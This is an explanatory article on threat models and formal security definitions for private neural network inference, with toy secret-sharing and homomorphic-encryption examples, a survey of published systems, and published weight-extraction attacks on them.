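# Threat models and security definitions for private neural network inference

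## Who takes part in private inference and which tools they use

Private inference means running a neural network on an input while keeping the input, the network's weights, or both hidden from another party. For example, a doctor may want a language model to summarise a patient's history without showing that history to the company that runs the model. The company may also not want to share the weights, which it spent money to train. Cryptographic protocols can protect the input, the weights, or both, but they differ in what they guarantee and whom the user must trust.

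### What a network computes

Inference is the use of a neural network after training has fixed its weights. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron with weights w = (2, −1), no bias, and input x = (3, 5) is small enough to follow by hand through a whole protocol. Its linear result is 2·3 − 1·5 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive.

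A neural network is built from layers. Mann, Weinert and colleagues' survey, *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, separates linear layers, which amount to multiplying the input by a matrix of weights, from the other layers, which are mostly nonlinear. The usual cryptographic tools compute weighted sums efficiently but handle almost everything else poorly.

A language model cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of transformer layers, which mix matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps such as softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. The model then has a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) explains that the program picks one token using these scores and repeats the process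 for the next, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 rounds of computation.

### Why encryption in transit does not hide a prompt from the provider

Most online services already use a protocol called TLS to encrypt what users send them. Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the current specification of TLS 1.3, defines its confidentiality goal as making data visible only to the two endpoints of the connection. For a chatbot, one endpoint is the user's device and the other is a machine run by or for the provider. TLS therefore prevents eavesdroppers on the network from reading the data but lets the provider read all of it. OpenAI similarly says it encrypts content at rest, meaning on disk, and in transit "between you and OpenAI".

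Kerner (2026) notes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the prompt is in memory as plaintext when the model starts to process it. End-to-end encryption, as used in messaging apps, would keep the provider from reading the prompt, but the provider's machines could not then easily process it. Green (2025) observes in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* that this limitation hardly matters for backups and private messages, which no server needs to process. A prompt, however, is useful to the user only if something processes it.

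De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, objects that when a provider promises not to store prompts or train on them, the data remain readable on its servers, and the promise cannot prevent a breach or a later change of terms. De Poorter is announcing a competing product, a language model that runs on encrypted data, but the objection is sound. Users could also run the model on their own hardware, if they can get the weights and have a strong enough machine, or rely on a secure enclave, a processor feature that shields a computation from the machine's operator. An enclave requires trust in the hardware and its manufacturer, while private inference in the cryptographic sense relies on mathematics and the protocol's assumptions about the parties.

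### Client, model owner and server

The client holds the input and receives the answer, the model owner owns the weights, and a server carries out the computation. In an ordinary hosted service the model owner runs the server, and many papers use "server" for both. That usage becomes ambiguous when the model runs on someone else's machine. A company that rents computing power for its own model may want to hide the weights from the server's operator as well as from the client. Some protocols divide the computation among several servers for that reason or to protect the client.

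In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, the client converts the prompt into tokens and then into numbers, encrypts the numbers and sends them to the server. The server holds the unencrypted weights of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and runs all 32 layers on the encrypted data. It returns an encrypted result that only the client can decrypt. The system treats the weights as public, so the model owner has no secret to protect and plays no part in the protocol.

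### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces called shares. Suppose the client wants to split 3, the first entry of its input, into two shares. It works modulo 64, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 64. It draws a random number between 0 and 63, say 20, as the first share. The second share is 3 − 20 = −17, which is the same as 47 modulo 64. Adding the shares recovers the secret, because 20 + 47 = 67, which leaves a remainder of 3.

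Someone who sees only the share 20 learns nothing about the secret 3. If the secret were 4, the other share would be 48, and if it were 0, the other share would be 44. The 20 fits every possible secret equally well because the client drew it without regard to the secret. The 47 alone also reveals nothing, since each of the 64 possible values was equally likely to come up as the second share. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) calls this perfect privacy: an incomplete set of shares has exactly the same probability distribution for any two secrets. More computing power does not help an attacker, because an incomplete set contains no information about the secret.

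The client must draw a new random number for each value it splits. If it reused 20 to split its second entry, 5, the second share would be 49. Whoever held 47 and 49 would know that the two entries differ by 2.

Parties can also compute on shares. To double the secret, each holder doubles its own share modulo 64: 20 becomes 40, and 47 becomes 94, which reduces to 30. The new shares add up to 70, which reduces to 6. Additions and multiplications by a known constant need no communication, but multiplying two secrets does. The usual method uses a Beaver triple, a set of shares that the parties prepare beforehand for two random numbers, a and b, and their product. To multiply secrets u and v, the parties reveal only u − a and v − b, in which the random numbers mask the secrets, and use these differences and the triple to compute shares of the product. Each triple can be used for only one multiplication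 because reusing it would leak data, as Mann and colleagues warn.

### Homomorphic encryption and its noise

Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that only another party can read. The client creates and keeps a secret key, and uses its keys to encrypt numbers as ciphertexts. It also gives the server evaluation keys, which the server needs for some operations on ciphertexts but cannot use to decrypt them. The server computes on the ciphertexts and obtains an encrypted result.

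In a toy version of the scheme, the secret key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 1024. To encrypt a message m, the client draws a random number a and a small random error e, and sends the pair (a, 7a + 16m + e). Multiplying m by 16 keeps the error from obscuring the message. For m = 3, with a = 500 and e = 2, the ciphertext is (500, 478). For m = 5, with a = 300 and e = −1, it is (300, 131).

The server knows the weights 2 and −1 but not the key. It doubles the first pair, subtracts the second and gets (700, 825). The client removes the mask by computing 825 − 7·700, which is 21 modulo 1024. It then divides by 16 to get 1.3125 and rounds to 1, the neuron's linear result.

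The small errors are the ciphertext noise, and they are there for security. Without them, each ciphertext of a known message would be a plain linear equation in the secret key, and an attacker could solve for it. With them, the attacker faces noisy equations, which become very hard to solve at realistic sizes. (The toy is not realistic. Anyone could try all 1024 keys. Actual schemes replace its single numbers with long polynomials.)

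Noise also limits what the server can do. In the example, noise of 2 and −1 became 2·2 − 1·(−1) = 5, so the final noise depends on the weights as well as on the errors the client drew. If it had grown past 8, the client would have rounded to the wrong number. Multiplying two ciphertexts makes noise grow much faster than adding them. Designers can choose parameters that leave enough room for the noise from a computation of known depth, or they can have the server refresh a ciphertext partway through to reduce its noise. This step, called bootstrapping, runs the decryption procedure under encryption and takes a lot of computation.

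Schemes differ in what they do with the noise at the end. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026) contrasts BFV and BGV, which recover the exact plaintext, with CKKS, which recovers an approximation. In the toy example, an exact scheme returns 1. CKKS skips the final rounding and returns 1.3125, the true result plus leftover noise. Real CKKS parameters use a far larger factor than 16, so the error is normally tiny, like rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic.

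Neural networks tolerate small errors, and Lim and colleagues describe CKKS as the main scheme in current machine-learning applications. It supports addition, multiplication and moving values around within a ciphertext, but cannot directly compute softmax or ReLU. Systems that use only CKKS approximate such functions with polynomials over the expected range of inputs.

### Combining the two tools

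A hybrid protocol computes linear layers under homomorphic encryption and nonlinear layers interactively, either on secret shares or with the client's help. Switching from one to the other requires a single random number.

In the example, the server holds the ciphertext (700, 825), which encrypts the linear result 1. If the server sent this back, the client would learn an intermediate value of the network. So the server draws a random mask, say 15, and subtracts it under encryption, which in the toy scheme means subtracting 16·15 = 240 from the second number. The client decrypts (700, 585), gets 805, divides by 16 and rounds to 50. The client's share is now 50 and the server's is 15. The shares add up to 65, which is 1 modulo 64, so together they give the linear result, but neither party knows it.

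The next step is ReLU, which the parties cannot apply to their shares separately because the sign of the hidden number depends on both shares. By the usual convention, the numbers from 32 to 63 represent negative values, so the client's share of 50 represents −14. Applying ReLU separately would change that share to 0 and leave the server's at 15, giving a total of 15 instead of the correct 1. The parties therefore run a joint protocol that gives them new random shares of ReLU(1) = 1, which they use in the next layer. After the last layer, the server sends its share to the client, who adds the two shares to get the answer.

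Yang and colleagues use the same masking step but do the encrypted work in advance. Their client encrypts a random matrix before it has an input, and later sends only a masked version of the real input. All three approaches are in active use. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 systems and counted 24 based on secure multi-party computation, 17 that use homomorphic encryption and 19 hybrids. Secure multi-party computation lets parties compute jointly on inputs they keep from one another, which these systems do mostly by secret sharing.

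### How the parties may behave

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from every message it sees. Papers also call it honest-but-curious or passive. In the example, a semi-honest server draws its mask at random, as the protocol requires, but keeps a copy of every ciphertext to study later. This threat is realistic, though it may look too mild to count as an attack. Evans and colleagues describe an operator who behaves properly today but whose stored records a thief might obtain next year.

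A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. The client could enter 51 in the ReLU step instead of its true share, 50, so the parties would compute on 2 instead of 1. A malicious server could swap the weights or leave out a layer. Protecting against such behaviour adds overhead, and most designers leave it out. Das and colleagues found 55 systems that assume semi-honest parties, four that allow for malicious ones and three whose assumption was unclear.

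Collusion means that two or more parties pool what they have seen. If the client had sent its share 20 to one server and 47 to another, neither operator could learn the secret value 3 alone, but they could recover it by exchanging shares. Semi-honest parties can also collude, because they can do this without breaking any rule of the protocol.

### The four questions of a threat model

A threat model specifies what is hidden, from whom, what those parties may do, and what may still leak. Calling a system "private" means little until its designers have specified all four. Das and colleagues compared every pair of their 62 systems and found that 1,422 of the 1,891 pairs conflicted on how the parties may behave or on their number and roles.

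Fan and colleagues' encrypted Llama hides the prompt, and every intermediate value that depends on it, from a server that follows the protocol but may analyse everything it receives. Their threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which exploit physical traces such as timing or power use, and servers that tamper with the computation. They treat the weights, the architecture, the cryptographic parameters, the running time and the length of the prompt as public, so the server may learn that a client sent 128 tokens but should not learn which ones.

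## Hiding the client's input and hiding the model's weights

Input privacy means that the server learns nothing about the client's input. Weight privacy is a separate goal, which means that the client learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. Fan and colleagues hide the prompt from the server but do not try to hide the weights from the client. Das and colleagues call the combination of input and weight privacy mutual privacy, and found it in 49 of their 62 systems.

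### Why neither goal implies the other

Both goals are defined by what a party cannot distinguish. The client's input is hidden if, for any two inputs of the same size, no one with realistic computing power can tell from what the server sees which one it is processing. The model's weights are hidden if, for any two sets of weights that give the same answers to the client's queries, what the client sees looks the same. The definition requires equal answers because the client is supposed to receive them, and different answers would reveal that the weights differ.

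A protocol can hide the client's input perfectly and still reveal all of the model's weights. For the neuron with weights (2, −1) and input (3, 5), the model owner could send the weights to the client, which would compute the answer, 1, on its own machine. The owner would receive nothing that depends on the input, so no amount of computing power would let it learn the input, but the client would know every weight.

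Alternatively, the client could send (3, 5) to the owner and get back 1. The owner then knows the input. The client knows only that three times the first weight plus five times the second equals 1, which fits (2, −1), (−3, 2) and many other pairs. Further queries would rule out some of these pairs, but only through answers the client is entitled to.

Running a downloaded model hides the client's input but reveals the weights, and an ordinary hosted service does the reverse. Neither protocol uses cryptography. Cryptography becomes necessary when a system has to hide both the input and the weights, or when the client wants to hide its input but cannot run the model itself.

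### Three published choices

Fan and colleagues' encrypted Llama serves a client that cannot run the public model on its own machine. Encrypted inference is slow, and the server took 366.4 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, for an input of 128 tokens. The client holds part of the model, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which does no harm while the weights are public. A company that trained the model further on its own records would need a guarantee that protects the new weights, and Fan and colleagues explicitly give none.

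*FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025) describes a framework for running image-recognition networks on CKKS ciphertexts. The server holds the weights, which may be proprietary, as plaintext. As with the encrypted Llama, only the client can decrypt the answer. *FHEON* assumes that both parties are semi-honest, but claims to protect only the client's data. Njungle and colleagues note that the framework could be extended to encrypted weights, but leave this out of scope.

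FHEON's weights have some practical protection against the client but no guarantee. The client receives only an encrypted prediction, but that ciphertext carries noise that depends on the weights, and the threat model does not address what the noise might reveal.

The model's weights need hiding from the server only if someone other than the model owner runs it. If the owner rents a cloud machine, its operator can read the weights from memory. This case is not unusual, and Njungle and colleagues describe providers that host their models on cloud infrastructure. One of their diagrams shows a user querying an "encrypted model" in the cloud, so a reader who saw only the diagram would think that FHEON hides the weights from the host, which its threat model does not cover.

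Two-sided protocols aim to hide both the client's input and the model's weights. In the hybrid protocol of *OptiPrime* (2026), the client should learn only the answer, while the input stays hidden from the server. The weights never leave the server, and masking keeps the client from working them out. In the earlier example, the client decrypted 50 instead of the true linear result, 1, so it did not get an equation about that layer's weights. The security proof in *EncFormer* (2026), another two-sided design, covers each party separately, because an argument about the server's view doesn't show what the client can learn.

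A single system can also use very different methods to provide the two guarantees. In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025) want to hide the input from the server and the weights from the client. They encrypt the input, but to save time, the client decrypts the result of every linear layer and applies the nonlinear function itself. A client that entered (1, 0) and then (0, 1) into the toy neuron would see its weights, 2 and −1. The server therefore shuffles each layer's results into a secret random order before returning them.

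*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks this kind of defence in language models. A list of 100 values has about 10^157 possible orders, which is too many to guess, so the attacker makes queries whose intermediate values are almost equal and lines up the shuffled lists by matching the nearest numbers. If one list comes back as (0.90, 0.12, 0.47) and the next as (0.48, 0.90, 0.12), the attacker can match 0.47 with 0.48 and pair the other values in the same way. With enough aligned lists, the attacker can solve a system of linear equations for the weights.

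The attack recovered weights very close to the originals on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, using about one dollar's worth of queries. The recovered rows and columns were in scrambled order, but a network built from them computes the same function. The attack broke weight privacy but not input privacy, since it gave the server no new information about anyone's input.

Biswas and colleagues tested image networks, and according to their analysis, the layers after the first reveal only which weight values occur, not their positions. The attack may not work on their system, but it shows that a huge number of possible orderings does not prove that the weights are private.

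### What counts as the model and what counts as the input

"Model privacy" can refer to the weights, the architecture or the training data. Das and colleagues include the architecture in their definition but note that in practice the term means the weights, and that the architecture and layer dimensions are usually visible. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) explains this choice by noting that the structure of current language models is largely standard and often public, whereas the weights carry the provider's intellectual property. A company with an unusual architecture would lose more by revealing it.

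Training data are harder to protect because even the permitted answers can reveal something about them. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training set. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared such attacks on fully exposed models with attacks on models that revealed only their predicted labels. The attacks were 1.37 times as accurate on the exposed models. Hiding the weights therefore helps, but even a protocol that hides them perfectly reveals the labels, which an attacker can still use.

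The weights do not always belong to the party that runs the server. In *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), the client adapts a public model to its own data, disguises most of the new weights with secret rotations and uploads them for the server to run. The method is not cryptographic, as the paper acknowledges. The client wants to keep both its input and its adapted weights from the server, and the server has no model of its own to protect. A definition of "weight privacy" therefore has to name the party that must not learn the weights.

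The client's output needs protection as well as the input. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, and requires that the server learn neither the user's input nor the output. A diagnosis is sensitive in itself, and it also carries information about the input. For example, a server that knows the weights (2, −1) and sees the answer 1 can rule out every input except those that produce a 1, such as (3, 5) and (4, 7). The leak is more direct with a language model, since a summary of a medical history repeats much of that history. The model also takes each token it has written as part of the input for the next.

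*SecDTD* (2026) points out that at least one party must receive the result for the computation to be useful. When the client receives it, the result must stay hidden from the server, but it is allowed to reveal something about the weights to the client.

The fact that the client made a query is also an asset, and encrypting the input does not protect it. The server receives the client's message, so it can record when the message came and from which account or network address. Biswas and colleagues list the number and size of messages among what their protocol reveals. If a service only checks for pneumonia, a query reveals that the client wants to check for pneumonia, even though the input is encrypted. Hiding that the client made a query requires other tools, such as an anonymity network.

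### Hiding only some of the weights

Designers can reduce computation by protecting only part of an asset. In *Encrypt What Matters*, Backour, Reyes and colleagues (2026) encrypt a sensitive region of the input and let the server compute in plaintext whatever does not depend on that region. The output is the same as under full encryption, but only the region marked as sensitive is kept private.

*Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues, 2022) describes a model owner who hands the computation to a cloud provider or another outside machine and so needs to protect the weights from the server. The owner reveals some weights and encrypts the rest, because multiplying two ciphertexts takes far more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number.

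The attacker is the semi-honest server. It knows the architecture and the revealed weights, and wants to build a copy that predicts as accurately as possible. It has a few examples for checking its copy but too few for training. Rizomiliotis and colleagues measure its success as

advantage = accuracy of the copy with the revealed weights − accuracy of the copy with no revealed weights.

A system is called λ-secure if no attacker with feasible computing time can gain an advantage greater than λ. In the ideal case, λ is zero and the revealed weights are useless for copying the model.

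The advantage was estimated using two small image networks, one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the other on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time. The attacker filled in the missing weights with one of four things: zeros, the average of the known weights in the layer, random numbers from a standard normal distribution, or random numbers from a normal distribution fitted to the known weights.

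Rizomiliotis and colleagues concluded from the CIFAR-10 results that an owner could reveal up to 80% of the weights "with practically no security impact", but their own figures are less reassuring. When a random 20% of the weights were encrypted and zeros put in their place, the attacker's advantage was 18.2 percentage points, compared with 70.5 for the complete model. Encrypting the largest weights instead reduced the advantage to 8.2 points, and encrypting a random 30% reduced it to 0.4.

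Encryption protected the digit network much less. The attacker kept 85.6 of a possible 89.2 points when a random 20% of the weights were encrypted, and still kept 72 when half were. A percentage that is safe for one network may therefore not be safe for another.

A more basic problem is that the definition covers every feasible attacker, but the experiments test only four ways of filling gaps. Each experiment gives a lower bound on what an attacker can gain, while security requires an upper bound. A result near zero may mean that the revealed weights are useless, or only that nobody has tried the right attack yet. Accuracy also doesn't measure the exposure of the weights as secrets in their own right, since the server has 80% of them exactly even if its copy predicts badly.

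Stronger attackers do much better against partial protection. Wei and colleagues hid selected neurons in the first two layers of a CIFAR-10 network, revealed the rest and let the attacker train a copy on the network's outputs. After 5,000 queries, the copy was 43 to 44 points more accurate than one made against a fully hidden network. Li, Zhang and colleagues examined schemes that shield part of a network in a secure enclave on the user's device. When attackers could start from public pretrained models, their copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those made against a fully shielded network, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was shielded. Earlier tests had suggested that the exposed part gave attackers little help.

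These attackers could query the model and see its answers. Rizomiliotis and colleagues' server cannot do this because it has no decryption key, but if the service is open to the public, the server's operator can sign up as a client or collude with one.

Wei and colleagues divide the network differently. The user runs a public image encoder, built without the service's private data, and only the small predictor trained for the service stays hidden. This division is more plausible because the exposed part contains nothing proprietary. Reusing the encoder gave attackers no consistent advantage over ordinary copying from the model's answers, though ordinary copying already reached 85.71% accuracy after 6,400 queries. This finding covers only the attacks that Wei and colleagues tried.

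The table pairs each goal with the party it protects against and shows what the three main examples claim. "Host" means a server operator other than the model owner.

| What stays hidden | From whom | Fan and colleagues | Njungle and colleagues | *OptiPrime* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Server | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Answer | Server | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Fact that a query took place | Server | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |
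| Weights | Client | Public | Not claimed | Claimed |
| Weights | Host | Public | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Architecture | Client | Public | Not claimed | Public |
| Training data | Client | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |

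## Defining security by comparison with a trusted party

The definitions of input and weight privacy given so far treat the two goals separately and don't require that the client get the right answer. Cryptographers usually replace them with a single comparison to an imagined trusted party who collects both secrets, runs the network and hands out the results. A real protocol is secure if taking part in it gives each party nothing more than the trusted party would have given them.

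Lindell (2017) explains in *How To Simulate It* that it is hard to state exactly what it means for an attacker to learn nothing, because the attacker may already know a good deal, such as that an encrypted message is in English. The definition of secure encryption therefore compares an attacker who sees the ciphertext with one who sees only the message's length. If the second can work out as much as the first, the ciphertext gives no extra help. The same approach works far beyond encryption. Goldreich (2010), in *General Cryptographic Protocols*, notes that any cryptographic scheme can be viewed as a protocol that implements a suitable functionality.

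### The ideal functionality for inference

An ideal functionality specifies what the trusted party takes in, what it computes and what it gives to each participant. For private inference between a client and a model owner who runs the server, the trusted party takes the input x from the client and the weights W from the model owner. It computes f(W, x), where f is the network's architecture, then gives the result to the client and only L to the model owner.

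L is the leakage, the explicit list of extra facts that the definition allows a party to learn. It usually consists of facts both sides need to run the protocol, so the client may know it too. For the toy neuron, x is (3, 5), W is (2, −1), and the client receives 1. L contains the facts that the input has two entries and that the parties share numbers modulo 64.

### Views and simulators

A party's view is everything it sees in a run: its input, its random choices and the messages it receives. A simulator is an algorithm that tries to produce a convincing copy of this view from only what the trusted party would have given. For semi-honest parties, a protocol is private if there are two efficient simulators such that

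Sim_C(x, f(W, x), L) ≈ the client's view

Sim_S(W, L) ≈ the server's view.

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. More exactly, for every efficient algorithm D that outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[D(simulated view) = 1] − Pr[D(real view) = 1]| ≤ ε(n),

where n is the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys, and ε is negligible: as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other fraction of this kind. D may know both x and W. Even someone who knows that the client entered (3, 5) must be unable to tell the server's real messages from simulated ones.

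The server can produce a simulated view from its own weights and L, without hearing from the client. If it could work out a patient's diagnosis from its real view, it could do the same from the simulated one, so the client's messages give it no new information.

The definition also needs a correctness condition: the client's output must equal f(W, x) except with negligible probability. Otherwise, a protocol in which nobody sends anything and the client always outputs 0 would pass, since an empty set of messages is easy to simulate. (If f makes random choices, Lindell compares each view together with both parties' outputs.)

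### Both simulators for the toy neuron

In the toy protocol, the client encrypts 3 and 5 as (500, 478) and (300, 131) and sends the ciphertexts to the server. After the masked linear step, the client holds the share 50 and the server holds the share 15. Suppose the ReLU protocol then gives the client a new share of 40 and the server a new share of 25. The server sends its new share to the client, who adds the two and gets 65, which is 1 modulo 64.

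Sim_S has the weights and L but neither the client's input nor its key. It draws its own key, say 9, and encrypts zero twice. With the same random numbers and errors as before, the ciphertexts are (500, 406) and (300, 651). It then draws a mask, as the server would, and a random number to stand for the server's new share. It uses the ReLU protocol's own simulator to produce the messages inside that protocol.

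The fake ciphertexts encrypt zeros instead of the true input, but at realistic key sizes nobody without the key can tell the difference. If some test D could distinguish the two views, an attacker could use D to break the encryption. The attacker would take ciphertexts of either the true input or zeros, build the rest of the server's view around them, and use D to decide which they were. Lindell describes this as typical of simulation proofs, in which the simulator supplies meaningless values and anyone who could detect them could also break the underlying assumption.

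Sim_C has the input (3, 5), the answer 1 and L. It draws a key and encrypts the input just as the client would. In place of the client's share, 50, it puts a random number from 0 to 63, say 22. The real share is 1 minus a mask that the server drew at random, so it has the same uniform distribution. The client's share after ReLU is also random, say 9. Sim_C needs the answer only to compute the server's last message. The client adds that message to its share and must get 1, so Sim_C sets it to 1 − 9 = −8, which is 56 modulo 64.

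The client's view contains the whole returned ciphertext as well as the number inside it. In the toy scheme, the client receives (700, 585). It drew the random numbers 500 and 300 itself, so it knows that 500w₁ + 300w₂ = 700. Together with the answer, 3w₁ + 5w₂ = 1, this gives both weights. Sim_C cannot produce the 700 without knowing W, so the toy protocol fails the definition, although its mask hides the linear result perfectly. To fix this, the server must re-randomise the ciphertext before returning it, for instance by adding a fresh encryption of zero, and must also hide the noise. The examples below assume that it does both.

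### Simulation and the two-input test

Input privacy, as defined earlier, requires only that the server cannot tell which of two inputs of the same size it is processing. For a semi-honest server that receives no output, this is equivalent to simulation-based security. If Sim_S exists, the server's views for two inputs with the same leakage are both indistinguishable from the simulator's output, and therefore from each other. Conversely, if the server cannot distinguish between inputs of the same size, a simulator can run the client's program on an all-zero input of that size. For more complicated leakage, the simulator needs a way to find an input consistent with L.

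The corresponding test for weights is weaker than simulation. It requires that two sets of weights look alike to the client whenever they give the same answers. Suppose a service is meant to reveal only a scrambled version of W, using a function that gives a different result for every W and that nobody can reverse in practice. A protocol that sends the client W itself passes the test, because no two sets of weights give the same answer. It fails the simulation definition, as it should, because Sim_C receives only the scrambled version and would have to reverse it to produce W.

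### Proving a network secure layer by layer

A single simulator for the dozens of layers in a large network would be unmanageable. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) shows how to split the proof into smaller ones. Designers first write a high-level protocol that calls on a trusted party for each subtask, and prove it secure. They then replace each call with a protocol that is secure for that subtask. The combined protocol stays secure as long as only one of these subprotocols runs at a time.

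In a hybrid protocol, one subtask is to give the two parties random shares of a linear layer's result, and another is to turn shares of y into fresh shares of ReLU(y). The security proof uses a chain of imaginary runs. In the first run, all messages are real. In each later run, a simulator produces the messages of one more subprotocol, until all messages are simulated. If there are J subprotocols and each replacement changes any test's result by at most ε, the first and last runs differ by at most Jε, which is still negligible for any network of practical size.

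A subtask's output can reveal too much even when the subtask is computed securely. Suppose the linear step gave its result directly to the client. For the input (1, 9), the toy neuron's linear result is 2 − 9 = −7, and the network's answer is 0. Even if the protocol for each step were flawless, the client would learn the −7, which the simulator for the whole network cannot compute from the 0. In the system of Biswas and colleagues, the client decrypts the shuffled results of every linear layer. A system like this can have a simulation proof only if its functionality lists those results among the client's outputs.

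Steps that end in random shares are also easier to prove secure. In the thesis *Foundations of Efficient and Secure Algorithm Development for Secure Multiparty Computation*, Pullonen-Raudvere (2024) argues that the usual definition is stronger than necessary when a protocol's outputs reveal nothing about its inputs. The thesis defines a weaker property for these protocols and shows that designers can often extend them to fully secure ones.

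### What changes for malicious parties

A proof of semi-honest security offers no protection once a party departs from the protocol. Lindell shows this with oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two bits and a receiver obtains one without revealing which. The receiver is supposed to prepare two numbers so that it can unlock only one bit, and Lindell proves the protocol secure against semi-honest parties. But a receiver that prepares both numbers the way it should prepare only the chosen one gets both bits, and the sender cannot detect this.

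A malicious client may ignore its given input x and use another. A simulator that starts from x and f(W, x) would then simulate the wrong run, so the definition has to change. For every attacker in the real protocol, the new definition requires an attacker in the ideal world that controls the same party and deals only with the trusted party. The attacker's output and the honest party's output, taken as a pair, must look the same in both worlds.

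In a proof, the ideal-world attacker is a simulator that runs the real attacker as a subroutine. It has to extract the input that the attacker is effectively using from the attacker's messages. It sends this input to the trusted party, gets the answer and completes the attacker's view to be consistent with that answer. The simulator can extract an input that the protocol hides from a real server because it has powers that the server lacks. It can rewind the attacker to an earlier point and try a different message. If the protocol makes the client prove that it knows what it encrypted, the simulator can also act as the verifier and obtain the secret.

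A client that enters 51 instead of 50 in the ReLU step raises the linear result from 1 to 2. In the ideal world, the client can only choose its input. The input (3, 4) would give 2 with these weights, but the simulator does not have the weights, and no single input raises the result by exactly 1 for all weights. If both weights were zero, every input would give 0. The simulator therefore cannot reproduce the attack, so the protocol is not secure against malicious clients.

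Canetti uses an example to show why the definition compares the two outputs as a pair. Parties A and B each hold a bit and want to learn whether the bits differ. A sends its bit to B, and B announces the result. The protocol reveals nothing it should not, because each party could work out the other's bit from the result anyway. The result also counts as correct, because it always fits some bit that B could have held. But B can wait for A's bit and then choose the result. With a trusted party, B would have to submit its bit without seeing A's. Checking secrecy and correctness separately does not detect this attack, but comparing the outputs jointly does.

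### Security with abort

No protocol can force a malicious party to keep sending messages. In the *Preface to Special Issue on General Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Goldreich (1999) recalls that, under a standard assumption, protocols exist for securely computing any functionality, provided that either most of the parties are honest or the dishonest ones can stop the run. When one of two parties is dishonest, there is no honest majority, so the dishonest party can stop the run.

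The usual two-party definition, called security with abort, includes this weakness in the ideal world. The trusted party gives the attacker its output first, and the attacker then decides whether the honest party gets its output or only a notice that the run was aborted. In many tasks, this lets a cheating party learn the result and withhold it from the other. This matters less for inference because only the client is due an output, so a malicious server can deny service but receives no result itself.

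The definition still restricts how the server may abort. In the ideal world, the server must decide whether to abort without knowing anything about x except L. If it can tamper with a real protocol so that the run fails for some inputs and succeeds for others, the failures depend on the client's data in a way the ideal world does not allow. The protocol is then insecure even though it never returns a wrong answer.

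### Many runs at once

The definitions so far are stand-alone, meaning they consider one run in isolation. Composition theorems extend the guarantee to sequential runs, but an inference service answers many clients at once. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, notes that some natural protocols meet the stand-alone definition but fail when an attacker coordinates just two overlapping runs.

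Universal composability (UC) strengthens the comparison by adding an environment, a program that represents everything outside the run, including users and other protocols. The environment chooses the parties' inputs, receives their outputs and can exchange messages with the attacker at any moment, whereas in the stand-alone setting it could act only before and after the run. It then guesses whether it is interacting with the real protocol or with the trusted party and a simulator. If no environment can tell the difference, the protocol stays secure inside any larger system, alongside any number of other runs. UC also covers trusted parties that keep a memory between requests.

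This guarantee is harder to achieve because the simulator can no longer rewind the attacker. The environment is outside the simulator's control and would keep a record of what happened. Lindell reports that without an honest majority, a large class of functionalities has no UC-secure protocol unless the parties have some trusted setup. One such setup is a common reference string, which a trusted source generates and gives to everyone. With it, UC-secure protocols exist for every functionality. The difference matters most for malicious parties, because a simulator for semi-honest parties never needs to rewind, since they follow the protocol.

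### A current functionality in detail

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) state a functionality and a theorem of this kind in *FESC*, which describes a hybrid system for long documents. It runs Mamba-2, a type of language model that carries a running summary through the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The functionality is

F(x, θ; μ) → (f(θ, x), ⊥).

The client supplies x, the server supplies the weights θ, and μ is public metadata. The client gets the model's output and the server gets nothing (⊥). The function f is the network as deployed, including its approximations and rounding, so numerical error counts as a loss of accuracy, not of privacy.

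The metadata μ contains the architecture, the dimensions of the data, the length of the text, the encryption parameters and the fixed schedule of steps. The full leakage is

Leak = (μ, sizes of all messages, abort status).

Zhu and colleagues also list the status of each object in the protocol, which the table rearranges by party.

| Object | Client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Input and secret key | Holds them | Learns nothing |
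| Weights | Learns only what the answer reveals | Holds them |
| Intermediate values | Sees random shares and masked numbers | Sees ciphertexts and random shares |
| Final answer | Learns it | Learns nothing |
| Metadata μ | Knows it | Knows it |
| Number and size of messages, abort status | Learns them | Learns them |

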